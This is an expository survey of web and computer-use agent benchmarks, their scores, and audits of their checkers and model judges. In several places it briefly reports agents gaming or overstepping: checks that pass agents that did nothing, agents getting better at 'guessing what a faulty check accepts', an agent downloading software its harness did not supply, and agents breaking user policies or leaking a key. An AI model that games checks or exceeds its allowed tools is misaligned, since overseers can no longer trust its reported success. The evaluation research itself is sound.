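*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a web agent and a benchmark to test it on, with 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. Some tasks are adapted from Mind2Web, and GPT-4 Turbo generated more from these examples. The benchmark excludes sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA. In one task, the agent has to find the price of a two-year protection plan for a PlayStation 4 on Amazon, but doesn't have to buy the plan.

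WebVoyager, an agent built by He and colleagues, worked from screenshots with numbered controls and could take up to 15 steps per task. It completed 59.1% of the tasks, compared with 40.1% for a version that read only the accessibility tree. Fewer than a quarter of the tasks had a stable reference answer, so people judged the runs from the screenshots and actions. GPT-4V was also tested as a judge and agreed with the people 85.3% of the time.

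Within about a year, the developers of OpenAI's Operator and of Browser Use, a popular harness, reported success rates close to 90%. Wizwand's *Browser Use on WebVoyager*, a list of results from April 2026, shows GPT-5 at 90.6% and MolmoWeb-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, at 78.2%. Scores this high make it hard to tell strong agents apart.

Scores on live websites depend partly on how researchers run the test. *Emergence WebVoyager*, an audit of the WebVoyager benchmark, set common rules for wording tasks, handling failures and judging results. Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator had a success rate of 68.6%, roughly 20 percentage points below the rate OpenAI had reported. Changes to the websites may explain part of the difference.

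### Online-Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues suspected that WebVoyager made agents look better than they were, so they built Online-Mind2Web, a harder live benchmark with 300 tasks on 136 websites. Of these tasks, 167 come unchanged from Mind2Web, 24 are rewritten Mind2Web tasks, 34 come from an earlier live version and 75 are new. Xue and colleagues removed ambiguous tasks and sites with strong protection against bots. They also promised that when a task stops working, they will replace it with a new one of similar difficulty.

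Each agent started on the relevant website and was told not to use Google Search. At least two people then judged every run from its screenshots and actions, and a third settled disagreements. The table compares the human verdicts with those of WebJudge, a language-model judge that Xue and colleagues developed and that ran on OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Agent | Success rate, people | Success rate, WebJudge | Agreement on individual runs |
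|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% |

Browser Use and Operator both scored close to 90% on WebVoyager, but on Online-Mind2Web, Browser Use scored 30.0% and Operator 61.3%. SeeAct, released in early 2024, did about as well as three newer agents. Longer tasks were much harder. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of the tasks that took a person up to five steps, but only 32.4% of those that took 11 or more.

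To find out why WebVoyager was easier, Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer, without using the website any further. It succeeded on 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks and only about 3% of the hard ones in that benchmark. This is strong evidence that many WebVoyager tasks barely test whether an agent can operate a website.

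The scoring also contributed. WebVoyager's model judge reads the agent's final answer, which sometimes contains invented details, and tends to accept them as true. On the Online-Mind2Web runs, this judge agreed with people at most 78.7% of the time. The ban on Google Search probably lowered the new scores too, since WebVoyager's own agent could use a search engine whenever it got stuck.

WebJudge first lists the key requirements of the task, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then rates each screenshot for relevance on a scale from 1 to 5 and keeps the ones above a threshold. Finally, it uses the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded, without considering the agent's final answer. This filtering of screenshots matters because Operator's runs often had more than 100 screenshots.

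With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on an average of 85.7% of runs, and its success rates differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 points. The difference in success rates is small because opposite errors cancel out. For Operator, agreement of 83.7% means about 49 disputed runs out of 300, but the two counts of successful runs differ by only nine. WebJudge must therefore have passed about 20 runs that people failed, and failed about 29 that people passed. It is accurate enough to give a rough success rate, but its verdict on a particular run would be wrong about one time in six.

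Like WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web is limited as a test of transactions because its example tasks are lookups, such as opening the reviews of a beef recipe or finding full-time legal jobs in San Diego County above a certain salary.

### Later scores and their judges

Reported scores on Online-Mind2Web have since risen above 90%. The table shows selected results from Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* list, as of April 2026, and one from Princeton University's HAL leaderboard.

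| Agent | People | WebJudge | Other or unnamed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use Cloud | – | – | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 93.0% |
| TinyFish | – | – | 90.0% |
| Yutori's Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% | – |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% | – |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% | – |
| GPT-5 with SeeAct | – | – | 42.3% |

The company behind Browser Use reported a score of 97.0% for it, judging the runs with a custom agent built on Anthropic's software. OpenAI used a different judge, which works from screenshots, for GPT-5.4's result and has not released the raw data. TinyFish published all 300 of its runs, so outsiders can at least check them. Another entry also has public results, but its score of 90.53% is impossible in a single run of 300 equally weighted tasks, so its developer may have left some tasks out.

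The highest human-judged score in the list is Navigator's 78.7%, reported by its own developer, Yutori. Yutori reported both kinds of score for Navigator and three rival agents. Changing the judge shifted the four agents' scores by 4 to 14 points and reversed the order of Claude 4.0 and Claude 4.5. A ten-point lead therefore means little if different judges produced the two scores. The rise since 2025 is probably real, given the size of the gains and the stronger models, but these figures don't show whether the best agents of 2026 complete 80% of the tasks or 97%.

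The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University, which created the benchmark, has tried to make results easier to compare by keeping separate leaderboards for human and automatic judging and requiring each run to start on the specified website. Human judging is expensive, though. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* offers it for $3,500 per set of 300 runs, enough to discourage a small team from testing every new version of its agent.

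Princeton's researchers ran the same models in two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser Use. Their *Online Mind2Web* page does not name the judge, but the results are still useful because one team did all the runs. GPT-5 had the highest score, 42.33% in SeeAct, but scored only 32.00% in Browser Use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher in Browser Use (38.33%) than in SeeAct (28.33%). Evidently, no single harness is best for every model. Princeton ran each combination of model and harness once, so differences of a few points could be chance.

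The cost differed even more than the success rate. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.00% of tasks in *Browser Use* at a listed cost of $1,577, and 36.67% in *SeeAct* at $246. According to the leaderboard, some of its listed costs are twice the true figure. Even if the Browser Use cost is overstated in this way and the SeeAct cost is correct, Browser Use cost more than three times as much for about ten more completed tasks.

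Princeton has paused adding new models, so its leaderboard can't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Some newer agents also study websites before starting a task. *WebNavigator* (2026) describes an agent that maps each website in advance, like the one in *ActionEngine*, and later takes the shortest route to the page it needs. The paper reports a state-of-the-art result on Online-Mind2Web. Exploring a live site carries risks, so the software has a list of hazardous controls that it must not click.

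### The same agent on different tests

GPT-4o running in Browser Use scores very differently depending on the benchmark. *WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 81.1% on WebVoyager and 13.2% on its own benchmark. The same agent scored 30.0% on Online-Mind2Web.

WebDS has 870 data-science tasks on 29 websites. An agent might have to download illness figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, calculate an average and post the result on Reddit. An error in either the browsing or the calculation ruins the result. People working under the same constraints succeeded on about 90% of tasks, so impossible tasks don't fully explain agents' low scores.

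The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The abstract of *WebDS* rounds the two figures to 80% and 15%, while Xue and colleagues put Browser Use's reported WebVoyager score close to 90%. The tests also use different scoring methods, and WebDS includes frozen copies of some sites, so the drop can't be attributed to the live web. But these details are far too small to explain a difference of more than 65 points. Anyone who had seen only the WebVoyager score would have badly overestimated how well this agent could do on a harder task.

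### Longer and broader trials

Each Online-Mind2Web task involves one website, but people often move between several. Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) built *Odysseys*, a benchmark of 200 long tasks, around this kind of browsing. They asked 248 people in the US and UK to label activities in their own Chrome histories, which produced 2,380 short browsing sessions. They discarded more than two-thirds of these and used GPT-5.4 to combine related sessions from the rest into 90 longer tasks. They wrote another 30 tasks themselves and had a model generate 80 more, which people reviewed.

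In one task, the user may need knee surgery and wants a spreadsheet of exactly ten suitable surgeons in New York City. The agent must check each surgeon's official profile to confirm that they perform the right procedures, leave every profile open in its own tab, and summarise which hospitals appear most often. GPT-5.4 completed the task in 93 steps.

Each task has three to 12 written requirements, averaging 6.1. A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, checks each requirement separately. The table gives partial scores and binary completion.

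| Model | Partial score | Binary completion | Binary completion, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9% | 44.5% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 33.5% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 31.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.4% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Opus 4.6 completed 97.8% of the easy tasks but only 12 of the 109 hard ones, partly because it was limited to 100 steps per task. It reached that limit on 39% of tasks, and when Jang and colleagues doubled the limit, it completed considerably more. Longer runs take more time and money, though, and a run of 100 steps already took about half an hour and cost about $2.50.

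Checking requirements one by one seems to make a model judge more reliable. On 120 of Opus 4.6's runs, a judge that worked this way agreed with people about overall success 92.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for an Online-Mind2Web-type judge that gave one verdict on the whole run. Part of this advantage may be because the people marked the same lists of requirements as the first judge.

Jang and colleagues also measure efficiency, by dividing the share of requirements met on each task, *s*, by the number of steps taken, *n*, and averaging over all *N* tasks:

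Efficiency = (1/*N*) × Σ (*s*/*n*)

GPT-5.4 scored 1.15% per step and Opus 4.6 scored 1.06%. GPT-5.4 mini scored 1.12% even though it completed only 10.5% of tasks. An agent can look efficient on this measure by doing the easy parts and stopping early. GPT-5.4 also often sent several actions in a single step, while Opus 4.6 always sent one.

Odysseys avoids completed purchases and form submissions, although an agent may have to put an item in a cart. Agents can therefore use some workarounds that would be useless in a transaction. When a website refused access, for example, Opus 4.6 sometimes read an old copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. An agent can find a class timetable this way but can't book a class, because booking requires access to the live website.

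In *WebRetriever*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) aimed for breadth instead, with 1,550 tasks on 800 websites. They chose high-traffic sites in eight sectors, from healthcare to industrial manufacturing, and added specialised professional ones. The benchmark has three parts. The first has 1,000 tasks in which the agent has to reach the right page. The second also has 1,000 such tasks but supplies a manual for the website, and 550 of them also appear in the first part, so results with and without the manual can be compared directly. The third has 100 tasks in which the agent has to find the page and extract a precise answer from its text, documents or charts.

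Success rates differed substantially between these settings, and Dong, Fu and colleagues conclude that reaching the right page is a poor predictor of whether an agent can finish the task. However, the last part had only 100 tasks, so chance alone could move an agent's score by up to ten points in either direction.

WebRetriever's judge also reads the requests that the browser sends to the website. If an agent has to find flights under $300 on a certain date, the final screenshot may no longer show the filters, but the request will usually contain the exact date and price limit. Dong, Fu and colleagues report that the judge agrees with people about 90% of the time. The method would suit transactions well, since an order or a return is a request with an item number and a quantity. However, WebRetriever's tasks are mostly searches for information.

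### Purchases stopped at the last click

ClawBench, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2026, comes closer to testing real transactions. Its 153 tasks on 144 live websites include purchases, bookings and job applications. For each task, a person first completes the process and identifies the final request that would place the order or send the application. The agent then works on the real site until it sends a matching request, which a browser extension records and blocks.

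In tests with people, the extension blocked the right request in all 153 tasks and never interfered with ordinary browsing. But it protects only against the action that Zhang and colleagues expected, so an agent that submitted some other form could still have a real effect.

The method also restricts which transactions the benchmark can include. Zhang and colleagues left out paid subscriptions, payments with no safe point to block them, tasks that need a code sent to a phone or a government ID, and processes with several irreversible steps. Many real purchases involve at least one of these. As in Mind2Web's recordings, the agent never sees a real confirmation page, because the website never receives the order.

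Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of eight models, completed only 33.3% of the tasks, even with the hardest cases removed. Qwen 3.5 followed with 26.1%. Every model failed on the same 68 tasks. Some agents could not get past bot defences, while others filled in the whole form but never pressed the final button.

GPT-5.4 completed 6.5% of tasks on ClawBench, compared with OpenAI's reported 93% on Online-Mind2Web. Its failures partly reflect the harness, in which it often gave up after a few actions. The judging also makes the score less reliable. According to the published percentages, the model judge passed ten of GPT-5.4's runs, a human reviewer passed 13, and the two disagreed on 23, so no run passed both unless one of these figures is a misprint. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge and the reviewer agreed on 93.5% of runs. GPT-5.4's score is good evidence that it did badly in this set-up, but weak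 evidence about which tasks it can do.

All eight models are now several releases old, so the best agents of late 2026 would probably do better.

### Users who set the tasks and judge the results

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users choose the tasks. A user sets up a cloud computer, perhaps by uploading a file or opening a website, and writes a request. Two agents then attempt it on identical machines. The user watches both recordings, marks whether each agent succeeded, and picks the better one or declares a tie before seeing the agents' names.

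After removing duplicates, unsuitable requests and very weak agents, Wang and colleagues had 2,201 votes from 1,058 users on 12 agents. About three-quarters of the users were paid crowd workers. These workers had to submit realistic tasks but didn't necessarily need them done.

Wang and colleagues turned the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. If two agents have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the probability that users prefer the first is:

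*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

| Agent | Rating | Tasks marked correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 1064 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 41.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 34.3% |

By this formula, users would prefer Claude Sonnet 4 to Operator in about 64% of comparisons. The ratings for CoAct-1 and GPT-5 are less certain because each is based on only about 110 votes.

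Several agents ranked differently with users than on OSWorld. Among the five agents that Wang and colleagues compared across benchmarks, UI-TARS-1.5 was second on OSWorld and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was third, but users preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Users also preferred it to Operator, which ranked first on WebVoyager among the agents compared.

Wang and colleagues give two explanations, one of which is that users ask for a wider range of tasks than OSWorld includes. To test this, they divided 1,000 user requests into those that resembled OSWorld tasks and those that didn't, and calculated the agents' ratings on each group. UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the OSWorld-like requests, which suggests that its OSWorld score overstated its general ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in both groups.

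The other explanation is that users care about how an agent works as well as whether it succeeds. They favoured agents that corrected their own mistakes and asked sensible questions over others that completed about as much work. This may be why CoAct-1 had a lower rating than Operator despite succeeding more often, though with so few votes the lower rating could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues found that correctness still had the largest influence on users' choices.

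People who later marked a sample of 100 runs agreed fairly well on which were correct, so the verdicts aren't arbitrary. But a user watching a recording can miss a wrong setting that a final-state check would catch. The tasks also cover all kinds of computer work, and few people would enter their own card details on a temporary machine shared with two unknown agents. The arena is useful evidence about which agents people like working with, but doesn't measure how often the agents complete a purchase.

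### Agents already in use

The most direct evidence would come from agents that people already use to shop and book. A sound study would report how many transactions users requested, how many went through, and how many were wrong or needed a person to step in. It would also have to count abandoned attempts, which a list of completed orders leaves out.

There appear to be no sound public figures on how often deployed agents succeed at real purchases, and the rate could be well above or below the 33.3% that the best model achieved on ClawBench. Shops may not be able to supply such figures. Zecchini (2026), in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, an article for the web consultancy MERJ, reports that businesses can see little of what agents do on their sites. The article also reports that agents' behaviour changed materially within months, so a failure from one December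 might not recur the following year. The agents' developers are better placed to measure success, since they can record both the request and the outcome, but they would be reporting on their own products.

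## Audits of tasks, checkers and judges

A score on WebArena, OSWorld or a live benchmark is only as reliable as the verdicts it is based on. Researchers have therefore begun to audit the benchmarks by rereading the task instructions, inspecting the checking programs, and comparing automatic verdicts with those of people who have studied the same trajectories.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a sound score. The first, task validity, is that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the skill the task targets. A return form that never loads would violate this condition, because even a perfect agent would fail. The second, outcome validity, is that the check passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. If the task were to return only a kettle, a program that passed an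 agent for returning a toaster as well would violate this condition. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks, including WebArena and OSWorld, and found that seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

They recommend writing a program that completes each task, which proves that the task is possible, and looking for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be broken. They also advise developers to freeze the test environment at release, which isn't possible for Online-Mind2Web and the other live benchmarks.

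### The review of all 812 WebArena tasks

For WebArena-Verified, ServiceNow reviewed every task, reference answer and checking program in WebArena by hand. The reviewers found vague instructions, checks that didn't match what the instruction asked for, and text comparisons that depended too much on wording.

One vague task asks for the "full address" of all US international airports within a 60-kilometre drive of Niagara Falls. According to ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes*, agents interpreted "full address" differently. One gave the street, town, county, state, postcode and country of Buffalo-Niagara International Airport. The corrected task specifies the name, state and postcode. That agent would probably still fail, because the documentation's example answer lists a second airport, at Niagara Falls.

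The old text checks rejected some correct answers and accepted some wrong ones. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), which compares automatic verdicts with those of experts, includes a run that was marked as failed even though the agent had correctly answered "Acadia National Park". An exact-match rule rejects the right name whenever an agent puts it in a full sentence. The right reply to WebArena's impossible request for the shop's phone number is "N/A", but Zhu and colleagues found that the language model marking such tasks also accepted an empty reply, so an agent that did nothing would pass. They also found that the substring check ignored any irrelevant material around the right answer. They estimate that WebArena's checks overstate performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. Agents can also pass the checks in several other agent benchmarks without doing the task.

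ServiceNow replaced substring matching with comparisons that depend on the data type. Its *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives the example of a request for the number of successful orders each month from January to May 2023. If an agent writes "Jan" and "March", the checker converts both to a standard form before comparing them with the expected answer. It does the same for dates, currencies, web addresses and coordinates, so it no longer needs a language model to recognise equivalent answers. For impossible tasks, the agent has to report a specific status, such as "not found" or "permission denied", instead of the catch-all "N/A".

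ServiceNow also changed how it verifies transactions. The new programs use recorded traffic between the browser and the site to check changes to the site's stored data, rather than looking for certain text on a page. The recorded traffic includes the address and type of each request and the site's response. A redesigned page is therefore less likely to break the check, and a researcher can rescore an old run without restarting the websites.

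This method works only if the agent uses a browser. Baya, an agent described in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), can also act through a site's programming interface. It can create the forum post that a task requests without sending the browser request that WebArena-Verified checks for, so the check would miss the success. Baya's developers combined ServiceNow's revised instructions with WebArena's original outcome checks to compare browser-only agents with agents that can also use the programming interface.

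For the one baseline agent that ServiceNow evaluated, the changes reduced false negatives (completed tasks marked as failures) by about 11%. The effect on success rates is harder to predict because the new checks also fail some answers that used to pass. Success rates should rise for agents that give correct answers in an unusual format and fall for agents that list every possible answer.

ServiceNow averages results within each template before averaging across templates, so a template with many versions counts no more than a template with one. It also reports 95% confidence intervals. Its hard subset of 137 tasks costs 83% less to run than the full set, but the hard subset in the released package has 258 tasks, so two scores on "WebArena-Verified Hard" may come from different sets of tasks.

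### Successes that checkers miss

Lù and colleagues measured errors in checking on a larger scale. Experts reviewed 1,302 trajectories from five web benchmarks, including WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena, and recorded whether the agent in each trajectory had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself unnecessarily.

The experts agreed with 83.8% of the passes from the benchmarks' own rule-based checks (precision), but the checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful (recall).

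These two figures determine how far a reported success rate is from the true one:

reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

Suppose an agent completes 150 of 300 tasks, a true success rate of 50%. With a recall of 55.9%, the check passes about 84 of the 150. With a precision of 83.8%, those 84 are 83.8% of all passes, so the check passes about 100 tasks in total, 16 of them wrongly. The reported success rate is therefore 33%.

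If a check understated every agent's success rate by a third, the ranking would stay the same. But recall can depend on an agent's habits. For example, two agents might each complete half of their tasks, with one replying in bare names and the other in full sentences. If a check with no false passes recognises 80% of the first agent's successes and 50% of the second's, their reported rates are 40% and 25%, a 15-point gap due only to how they write their answers.

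Model judges are more flexible about wording, but Lù and colleagues found none with a precision above 70%, meaning that experts considered at least 30% of the runs each judge passed to be failures. This is compatible with the fairly high agreement reported for some other judges, such as Online-Mind2Web's 85.7%, because agreement also counts failures that both sides recognise. When successes are rare, high agreement is therefore weak evidence that a pass is correct. For example, if 20 of 100 runs succeeded, a judge that passes 16 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 failures agrees with the experts on 88 runs, but its precision is only 16/24, or 67%.

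Checks still mark some successful runs by newer models as failures. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks from WebArena, once in each of four set-ups. Reviewers then examined every run that the original checks had marked as failed. They changed a verdict if the answer was equivalent to the reference, contained harmless extra text or listed items in a different order when the order didn't matter. They gave no credit for an unfinished form or for the agent's own claim of success. In one run, the agent entered the dates for a sales report but never ran the report, so the reviewers left it marked as failed.

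| Set-up | Passed by the original checks | Passed after human review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) |
| 15 steps, with written guidance | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) |
| 25 steps | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) |
| 25 steps, with written guidance | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) |

The review raised the measured success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. If all the original passes were correct, the checks had a recall of 75% to 84%. This was considerably better than in the expert study but still low enough to mislead. In runs without written guidance, for instance, the original checks made raising the step budget from 15 to 25 appear to reduce the agent's successes by six. After the review, the difference was one.

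Gan and colleagues reviewed only failed runs, as did Dong and colleagues, who found that 15.3% of 150 recorded failures were wrong. Corrections from either audit could only raise the scores, and neither audit can show how many runs were wrongly recorded as passes.

### OSWorld's repairs and remaining errors

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before its release in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, the lab collected about 300 reports of problems. A team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing these problems for OSWorld-Verified.

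Many of the problems came from live websites. One task relied on an export feature that speedtest.net had since removed, and other sites blocked the virtual machines as suspected bots. XLANG Lab replaced the ticket seller SeatGeek with Ticketek and extended the booking periods in some tasks from four months to eight or more. It also rewrote some checks to compare the page's URL instead of its code, which changes more often.

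Other checks rejected valid solutions. One task asks the agent to join two data files but doesn't say what to do with their header rows, so the repaired check accepts every valid way of joining them. Another task, about changing the background in a code editor, was meant to be impossible, but agents found they could do it by installing an extension.

Some tasks could fail before the agent did anything. In one, a set-up script moves the cursor to the ninth line of a document, which works only if the word processor has finished loading. That could take a minute the first time it opened on a new virtual machine. XLANG Lab noted that the speed of a researcher's computer could therefore affect an agent's score.

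Zhu and colleagues found that changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld. They estimate that this lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the leading open agent, by 28 percentage points. That estimate is probably too high, because the 13 tasks make up 28% of the section, and the agent would have lost that much only if it could have passed all 13 in working order. Across all of OSWorld, 13 tasks can change a score by at most 3.5 points.

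OSWorld has continued to change since the repairs. XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the checks and rewrote instructions only when necessary. But Epoch AI, which reviewed a later version, reports that the July 2025 update changed most of the instructions, and that about 10% have changed since. If a repair makes an impossible task possible, scores can rise even if the agents haven't improved.

One of Epoch AI's reviewers examined all 361 tasks that most researchers run, and another checked a random sample. They judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one task, the user asks for rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the check also requires the pick-up and drop-off times to be noon, which the user never mentioned. In another, the user asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit" from a spreadsheet magnified to 260%, but the check accepts any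 reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

The best agent's score of 90.2% in August 2026 is therefore about as high as the test can meaningfully measure, unless later repairs have removed many of these errors. An agent that gained another five points might have done so by getting better at guessing what a faulty check accepts.

Epoch AI also found that about 15% of OSWorld's tasks require only a terminal. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with typed commands and short programs, such as a script that fills blank spreadsheet cells. Agents with tools for running code scored considerably higher than those limited to the graphical interface. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes downloaded spreadsheet software even when its harness didn't supply tools for running code.

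An agent could gain many points on OSWorld through better programming without getting better at web transactions. Using a script is a good way to edit a spreadsheet, and many users wouldn't mind, but it is little evidence that the agent can return a kettle through a shop's website, where it usually has to use the form.

### Corrections in both directions

These audits raise some scores and lower others. Human review found additional successes on WebArena, but Zhu and colleagues also found passes that agents hadn't earned. Broken websites lowered scores on OSWorld. *Emergence WebVoyager* found ambiguous tasks and inconsistent testing procedures in evaluations on WebVoyager, which uses live websites. Under the paper's common rules, OpenAI's Operator scored much lower than OpenAI had reported.

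The errors these audits found are too small to explain the long-run gains. WebArena's best reported score rose from 14.4% in 2023 to 74.3% in 2026. The smallest improvement the audits reasonably allow comes from assuming that the 2023 checks had the precision and recall that Lù and colleagues measured, and that the 2026 score is 5.2 points too high. The true rates would then be about 22% and 69%, still a threefold increase. Epoch AI concluded that much of the rise in OSWorld scores from less than 10% to almost 70% reflected better computer use, and scores have risen since.

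Small differences in score are less reliable. The corrections in the WebArena-Lite audit were as large as 8.5 points, more than enough to reorder the top three agents on WebArena.

### What a pass leaves out

Even a perfect check of the requested change can miss unwanted changes elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend also checking parts of the site or computer that should stay the same. This is practical for a few orders in a copy of a shopping site, but much harder on a whole computer, where programs constantly change files for legitimate reasons.

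OSWorld 2.0 keeps its safety reports separate from its scores, which helps a developer tell an incapable agent from a careless one. However, a headline score that does not reflect a leaked key, as in the GitLab workflow, is misleading to a customer choosing an agent.

An agent can also complete a task while breaking a user's rules. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) gives agents explicit policies, such as asking for consent before certain actions, and measures "completion under policy". If *c* is 1 when the agent completes a task and 0 otherwise, and *v* is 1 when it obeys every applicable policy and 0 otherwise, the measure over *N* tasks is:

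Completion under policy = (1/*N*) × Σ (*c* × *v*)

An agent that completes 60 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 20 of them scores 40% under policy. In tests of three agents, the average score under policy was less than two-thirds of the ordinary completion rate. These agents are old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact ratio may no longer hold. Every failed run scores zero, whether the agent gave up harmlessly or broke a rule, so Levy, Wiesel and colleagues also report rule breaches separately.

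Most benchmark scores are also a poor measure of consistency. An agent that scores 75% with one run per task may always succeed on three-quarters of the tasks and always fail on the rest, or it may have a 75% chance of succeeding on each task. In the second case, it would have only about a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of placing the same grocery order correctly four weeks in a row. Running each task several times would distinguish the two cases, but it multiplies the cost of the test.

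In the WebArena-Lite audit, Gan and colleagues ran each task once per set-up. Adding written guidance at 25 steps changed the outcome of 34 tasks, 20 for the better and 14 for the worse. Some of these changes may be due to chance, and only repeated runs could show how many.

Repeating a task on a perfectly reliable website misses some of the variation a customer faces. In *WAREX*, Kara and colleagues simulated common website failures by interfering with the network traffic between the agent and the site. Success rates fell significantly on the WebArena, WebVoyager and REAL benchmarks. This is good evidence that scores from smoothly running sites overstate how well agents cope with ordinary faults.

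A success rate also does not show what each success costs. Dong and colleagues propose dividing the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, by the number of verified successes. The total covers the agent's model, its tools, the test environment and the verification. Checking errors distort the cost per success too. In the earlier example, the agent completed 150 of 300 tasks but the check passed only 100. If each attempt cost $1, the measured cost per success would be $3, when the true cost was $2.

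## Which skills fail, from recorded runs

A success rate shows how often agents fail, but not which skills they lack. Researchers look for the cause of each failure by reading the trajectory of the run. Most of this work covers computer tasks of all kinds, so only part of the evidence comes from orders and web forms.

### An audit of 150 failed runs

Dong and colleagues took 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently read every run, including its screenshots. They disagreed about the verdict or the cause in 74 runs. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 runs and 30 of the others, without seeing the models' labels or each other's.

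The annotators first decided whether the agent had really failed. The table includes AssistantBench, a set of research questions that agents answer on the open web.

| Benchmark | Runs | Real failures | Successes marked as failures | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
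| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. WebArena marked an agent as failing even though it had correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top ten posts. In AssistantBench, a search for a restaurant ran into a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

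WorkArena's checks, which read the records and fields that the agent was supposed to change, produced no wrong verdicts in 24 runs. This is encouraging for transactions, because a return or an order also leaves a record. With so few runs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

The overall figure depends a good deal on who judges the runs and whether they see screenshots. On the 104 runs that all four annotators read, the share of verdicts they considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude to 20.2% for one of the human groups. With screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 14 successes that a benchmark had marked as failures, compared with eight without them.

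Dong and colleagues then gave each of the 122 real failures a cause.

| Cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had no effect | 36 | 29.5% |
| Kept returning to a plan that didn't work | 20 | 16.4% |
| Broke a requirement of the task | 18 | 14.8% |
| Chose the wrong control or coordinates | 9 | 7.4% |
| Stopped too early | 8 | 6.6% |
| Used a tool wrongly or reached its limits | 6 | 4.9% |
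| Relied on a feature that didn't exist | 5 | 4.1% |
| Checked the result wrongly or not at all | 4 | 3.3% |
| Lost information from an earlier step | 2 | 1.6% |
| Other or ambiguous | 14 | 11.5% |

The most common failure, repeating an action that has no effect, is also the easiest to recognise. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Dong and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a simple program that would flag such runs by looking for repeated actions with an unchanged screen. It might also flag an agent waiting for a slow page.

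These counts describe fairly old agents. The 93 web runs come from the collection that Lù and colleagues released in April 2025, so the agents in them are at least 20 months old. The other 57 runs come from three sets published with OSWorld-Verified, which dates from July 2025.

### One failed return, coded by its earliest error

Dong and colleagues attributed each failed run to a single cause, the earliest error that made it fail. Suppose, for example, that an agent tries to return a cracked kettle from an order placed in March.

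| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the March order | The right page appears |
| 2 | Decides to open the kettle's details but clicks the toaster's link | The toaster's page opens |
| 3 | Notes the item number and opens the return form | The number belongs to the toaster |
| 4 | Enters the number, selects "Arrived damaged" and clicks "Submit" | A message says that clearance items can't be returned |
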